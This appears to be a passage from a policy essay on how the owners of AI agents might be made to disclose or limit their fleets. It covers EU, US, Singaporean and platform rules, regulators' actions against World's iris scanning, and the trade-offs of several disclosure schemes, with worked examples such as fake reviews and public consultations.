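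The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", which the relevant paragraph of Article 50 doesn't mention. If every agent did this honestly, a shopper could sort the hundred blender reviews by owner. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The passage also doesn't say whether a pseudonym would be enough, and an agent can only pass on the name it was given, which could be false.

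The Act puts this duty on the provider of the system. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has narrower duties, such as labelling deepfakes. Someone who uses AI for purely personal reasons has none of the deployer's duties. If the blender company hires an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency, the company isn't a deployer. The Act's duties therefore fall more on the operator than on the principal.

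The disclosure duty applies to open-source agents, but the guidelines only encourage developers who release only a model to build in disclosure. Anyone who assembles their own agents from an open-weight model can easily leave it out. The duty doesn't cover background traffic between agents that never reaches a person. It may not cover much of Moltbook either, because the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange and people can only watch the site.

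The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect the names and contact details of traders, but not of people who review products. It requires platforms to show who is behind an advertisement. The largest platforms must also assess the risk that people will manipulate their services with fake or automated accounts.

These extra duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act lets platforms leave bots out of this count if they can do so without more tracking. It doesn't require them to track anybody to find duplicates, because lawmakers chose a less accurate count to protect privacy.

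The Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it bars them from falsely claiming to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that supposedly marked a verified account. Moltbook's "human-verified" label could be similarly misleading, since the site only checks that an agent's owner has an X account and an email address.

Every EU member state must also offer a digital identity wallet, an app that lets people prove things about themselves, by the end of 2026. The European Commission suggests that wallets could hold signed statements about an agent's identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. Using a wallet is voluntary, and the law lets people use pseudonyms where a service doesn't need their legal name. But the law doesn't limit them to one pseudonym per site, so a site would need an extra rule to count wallet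 holders.

### American rules

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but it exempts anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot. The blender company could comply by adding "I am a bot" to all hundred reviews, and a shopper still wouldn't know that they came from one company.

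California's bot law applies only to accounts whose posts are all, or nearly all, automated, and it exempts platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). A bill to widen the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), has been stuck in committee since August 2025. California already has stricter rules for automated phone calls. A person must come on the line first and give the name, address and phone number of any organisation behind the call, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state therefore has a precedent for requiring disclosure of who is behind automated speech, at least when it interrupts someone at home.

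The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 comes closest to regulating the number of accounts one person controls. It bans getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused a ticket broker of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. The accounts averaged about 5.6 tickets each, which is within the limit, so the alleged offence shows up only when someone links them. The law makes it illegal to hide other accounts in order to beat a limit, but it doesn't require buyers to disclose them, so sellers and investigators have to find the links themselves.

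### Platforms and organisations

Platforms can set stricter rules than governments do, because users who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. Facebook allows one personal account per person, though people can add extra profiles to it. Reddit allows several accounts but bans using them to vote more than once on the same post. X has required bot accounts that use its programming interface to show who is responsible for them. How well these rules work depends on how well each platform can spot people who break them.

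Wikipedia has the most useful rule for counting. A bot needs approval before it can edit at scale, and its page has to identify its operator, who may use a pseudonym. Anyone can therefore see which approved bots have the same operator without learning that person's legal name. The rule works well for people who want permission to run a bot, but it doesn't help count people who secretly run many accounts, because they won't apply for approval.

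In Singapore, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also recommends linking each agent to whoever is responsible for it. An organisation would give every agent its own cryptographic identity, tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and list all its agents in a central system. The list would show how many agents each employee or department had, as long as whoever was counting traced the supervising agents back to a person. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

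The US standards institute NIST is working on the same problem inside companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, but leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper received over 600 formal responses. NCCoE still invites comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so a standard probably won't be finished soon.

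A company can make its staff register their agents and can switch off any that aren't registered. Nobody can do this across the open internet because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it has no central governing authority. The frameworks that answer all the questions in the table therefore apply mostly in settings like companies, where counting was already easiest.

### How much should owners have to reveal?

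Some people want every agent to be traceable to a named person, mainly for accountability. If an agent defrauds someone or breaks into a computer, the victim needs a person to sue for damages, and a pseudonym doesn't identify one. A register of names would also let investigators find every agent a suspect runs.

People could disclose which agents they run without making their names public. A car's number plate lets a witness report a driver without knowing who it is, and the authorities can look up the owner. An agent could carry a similar number, and getting the name of the person who runs it could require a court order. But somebody would still hold a list of everyone's agents, and whoever controlled or stole the list could search it.

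Adler and colleagues want to avoid such a list, so they favour personhood credentials with an anonymous limit per person. They worry that if AI-driven deception overwhelms websites first, institutions will panic and adopt identity systems that tie people's legal names to a complete record of their online activity. They mention a Chinese government proposal to link online activity to legal identities, which privacy advocates criticised.

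An anonymous limit works well against fake crowds, but it does little for victims of theft or fraud. If a credential holder's agent defrauds someone, the site can ban the holder, but the victim has nobody to sue.

A third approach is to require disclosure only from people with large fleets, or only when agents do something consequential, such as spending money or lobbying. This would spare hobbyists and focus on the owners who can distort a count the most. But a size threshold is easy to dodge. If everyone with at least 50 agents had to register, a person with 490 could put 49 under each of ten names. To catch them, a regulator would have to discover that the ten names belonged to one person, which is the problem the register was supposed to solve.

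US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. An agent law could likewise make it illegal to split a fleet of agents to hide its size. Prosecutors would still need evidence of the split, but they wouldn't have to prove that the agents had done anything else wrong.

Opponents of disclosure requirements often start by citing the right to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Margaret McIntyre, working almost alone, had written and handed out leaflets against a school tax and signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The court protected her right not to give her name even though she had presented herself as a group.

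McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission doesn't settle how a court would rule on a thousand agents. McIntyre signed her leaflets as a group, but she didn't invent members for it, and readers could see one woman handing them out. Someone who runs a thousand agents with separate names and life stories makes a much more specific false claim. Courts have also accepted disclosure rules for election spending more readily than bans on anonymous leaflets. A narrow rule about fleets of agents would therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than a requirement to name the owner of every agent.

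Surveillance is another objection. People use agents to ask about illnesses, look for new jobs and contact journalists, so a register of agents could reveal a great deal about their owners. A rule that required official identification would also exclude everyone who has none, and even people with documents may distrust the available issuers.

An issuer that decides who counts as a person can also refuse or cancel somebody's credential. Letting people choose between issuers would protect them from this, but it would also loosen the limit per person.

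A disclosure rule aimed only at agents would also affect people who have none. An undeclared agent looks like a person, so a site that wants to catch undeclared agents has to ask its human users for proof that they aren't agents. This seems to be the opponents' best argument, because a duty that sounds modest and applies only to agents' owners could become an identity check for everybody.

They can also point out that much of the harm is already illegal. US and EU rules ban fake consumer reviews, so the blender company would be breaking the law even if nobody had to register their agents. But bans on deception help only after someone discovers it, and a company running a hundred careful agents may never be caught.

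### Why regulators acted against World

Data protection authorities have acted on such privacy objections in the case of World's iris scans. In March 2024 Spain's authority, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity, which developed the system, to stop collecting and using personal data in the country. The AEPD had received complaints that the project took data from minors, gave people too little information and didn't let them withdraw their consent, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024).

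World's data protection officer replied that the AEPD was getting around the normal EU procedure and spreading "inaccurate and misleading claims", and that it had for months ignored the project's attempts to explain its technology. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court* reports that the order lasted three months and that Spain's High Court refused to suspend it. The AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) records that when the order expired, the company made a legally binding promise not to restart in Spain until the authority in Bavaria, where it has its main European base, had reached a decision.

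The Bavarian authority, BayLDA (2024), had been investigating World since the preparations for its launch in spring 2023. In December 2024 it reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text in a database for almost ten months. It also ordered the foundation, once the decision became final, to erase the codes it had collected through its European company since July 2023. According to ID Tech, World had to get explicit consent for some of its processing and set up a proper way for people to have their data deleted.

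The chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity said that the decision concerned processes the company had abandoned. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* reports that the company says it now encrypts each code, splits it into three pieces and deletes it from its own systems. This reasonably answers the complaint about plain text, but it doesn't excuse the earlier storage or settle whether the new method is lawful.

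In February 2026 the AEPD warned the company again, days before a planned reopening in Barcelona. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* explains that the warning was neither a ban nor a finding that World had broken the law. Tools for Humanity had argued that its system checks whether someone is unique, not who they are, and so doesn't process specially protected biometric data. The AEPD doubted this because the iris code distinguishes one person from another. It also thought the company's privacy policy didn't explain the legal basis for the processing, and that people had limited control over data they could reach only through the company's app.

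The company had also replaced its cryptocurrency reward in Spain with offers such as digital subscriptions. In January 2025, Brazil's authority told the company to stop paying people for scans because the money could undermine their freedom to refuse.

Some of these problems have straightforward solutions, such as encryption, age checks and clearer notices. The right to erasure is harder to reconcile with counting. If World deletes every trace of Ana's iris, it can't recognise her when she comes back, and she can enrol again as a new person. If it keeps enough to recognise her, a regulator may decide that it still holds her personal data. When the code is split among several parties, none of them can read it alone, but together they can still find a match. World's case depends on regulators accepting that the split code counts as anonymous.

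The AEPD also wanted the company to consider whether a method without biometrics would work equally well.

### Trying the options in three places

Whether a rule can be applied to people in other countries depends mostly on who enforces it. A site that checks credentials at sign-up can apply the same test to users in any country, but a law that orders owners to register needs a court that has jurisdiction over them.

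| Option | What others would learn | Who might be shut out | Enforcement across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every agent | A name, or a number that a court can trace to one | People without documents or who fear being identified | Weak unless countries share registers |
| An anonymous limit per person | Which accounts on one site use the same credential | People without an accepted credential | Sites can enforce it themselves |
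| Disclosure of large fleets | The fleets that owners admit to | Almost nobody | Weak against owners abroad |
| Disclosure for consequential uses | Who is behind a purchase or a campaign | People who can't use the regulated service | Works where a local firm handles the activity |

Suppose 400 accounts comment on a newspaper article and one campaign runs 150 of them. If the newspaper allowed only one account per credential, the campaign would have to buy or rent 150 credentials. Someone once reportedly charged $30 for a World ID. At that price, 150 would cost $4,500, which is probably too much to spend on one article but not on a year of articles. The newspaper would learn how many credentials its commenters had used, but not their names.

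The newspaper could let readers without a credential comment but leave their votes out of its ranking of popular comments. This would protect a whistleblower who didn't trust any issuer, and the campaign's unverified agents would gain less from voting for one another. The newspaper would also have to decide which foreign issuers to trust, since a corrupt one could sell thousands of credentials. If it accepted only domestic issuers, it would lose readers abroad.

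Requiring people to disclose large fleets would do much less. An honest public relations firm would label its agents, but a troll farm in another country would ignore the rule, and the newspaper couldn't tell the troll farm's agents from readers. Requiring real names would be excessive. South Korea tried something similar in 2007, when it began making large websites verify people's identities before they could post. Its Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in 2012, partly because users could avoid it by moving to foreign sites. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the personal data of about 35 million users from one Korean internet company.

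In a public consultation, officials need to know whether commenters are local as well as whether each comment comes from a different person. If a city is planning a road, a thousand real people on another continent shouldn't count as a thousand residents. A local credential could prove that its holder lives in the city without revealing their name. But it could exclude undocumented residents, who may live beside the road, and companies, which have a legitimate interest but aren't people.

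The city should therefore read every comment and use the credentials only for counting. Suppose it receives 20,000 comments, of which 3,000 have a local credential. If 55% of the verified comments oppose the road and 95% of the unverified ones do, officials have a good reason to look for a campaign. The gap wouldn't prove that one exists, because residents who distrust the city may be less likely to want its credential and also less likely to support its road.

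Requiring disclosure for consequential uses would complement this. An agency could require a firm that submits comments in bulk to name its client and say how it got each person's consent. In the net neutrality case, this would have put Broadband for America's name on more than 8.5 million comments from the start. The firms that faked people's consent might have lied in their disclosures, but a false statement to the government is easier to prosecute than a vague plan to create the appearance of support. An agency can refuse bulk submissions from a foreign firm that won't name its client, but it can't stop the firm from sending the same comments one at a time.

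The case for a traceable name is much stronger in a payments market, because people can lose money and victims need someone to pursue. Banks already know who their customers are, so an agent that pays by card could show the shop a code that its bank can trace to the cardholder, and the shop wouldn't need the cardholder's name.

An anonymous limit per person would stop one buyer from taking all the discounted blenders, but it wouldn't help a seller whose customer had paid with a stolen card. It would also work poorly for businesses, since a company may have good reasons to run 500 purchasing agents and can't be verified by an iris scan. A size threshold makes more sense for businesses, and a bank can apply one to the accounts it holds without asking customers how many agents they run.

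Identity checks in this market would exclude many of the roughly 1.3 billion adults who have no account with a bank or mobile money service. Regulators could exclude fewer of them by allowing small payments without identification, but someone running many fake reviewers could use the same exemption. At six cents a review, 10,000 reviews cost $600, and no single payment would stand out. A limit on unidentified payments would have to apply to each owner's total, so regulators would still have to recognise when many wallets have the same owner.

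Payments have an advantage across borders, because most countries have agreed to common standards against money laundering, and a bank that ignores them risks losing access to other banks. Governments can put the same pressure on cryptocurrency exchanges. They have much less control over two agents that pay each other directly from private wallets, at least until one of the owners wants to exchange the money for dollars.
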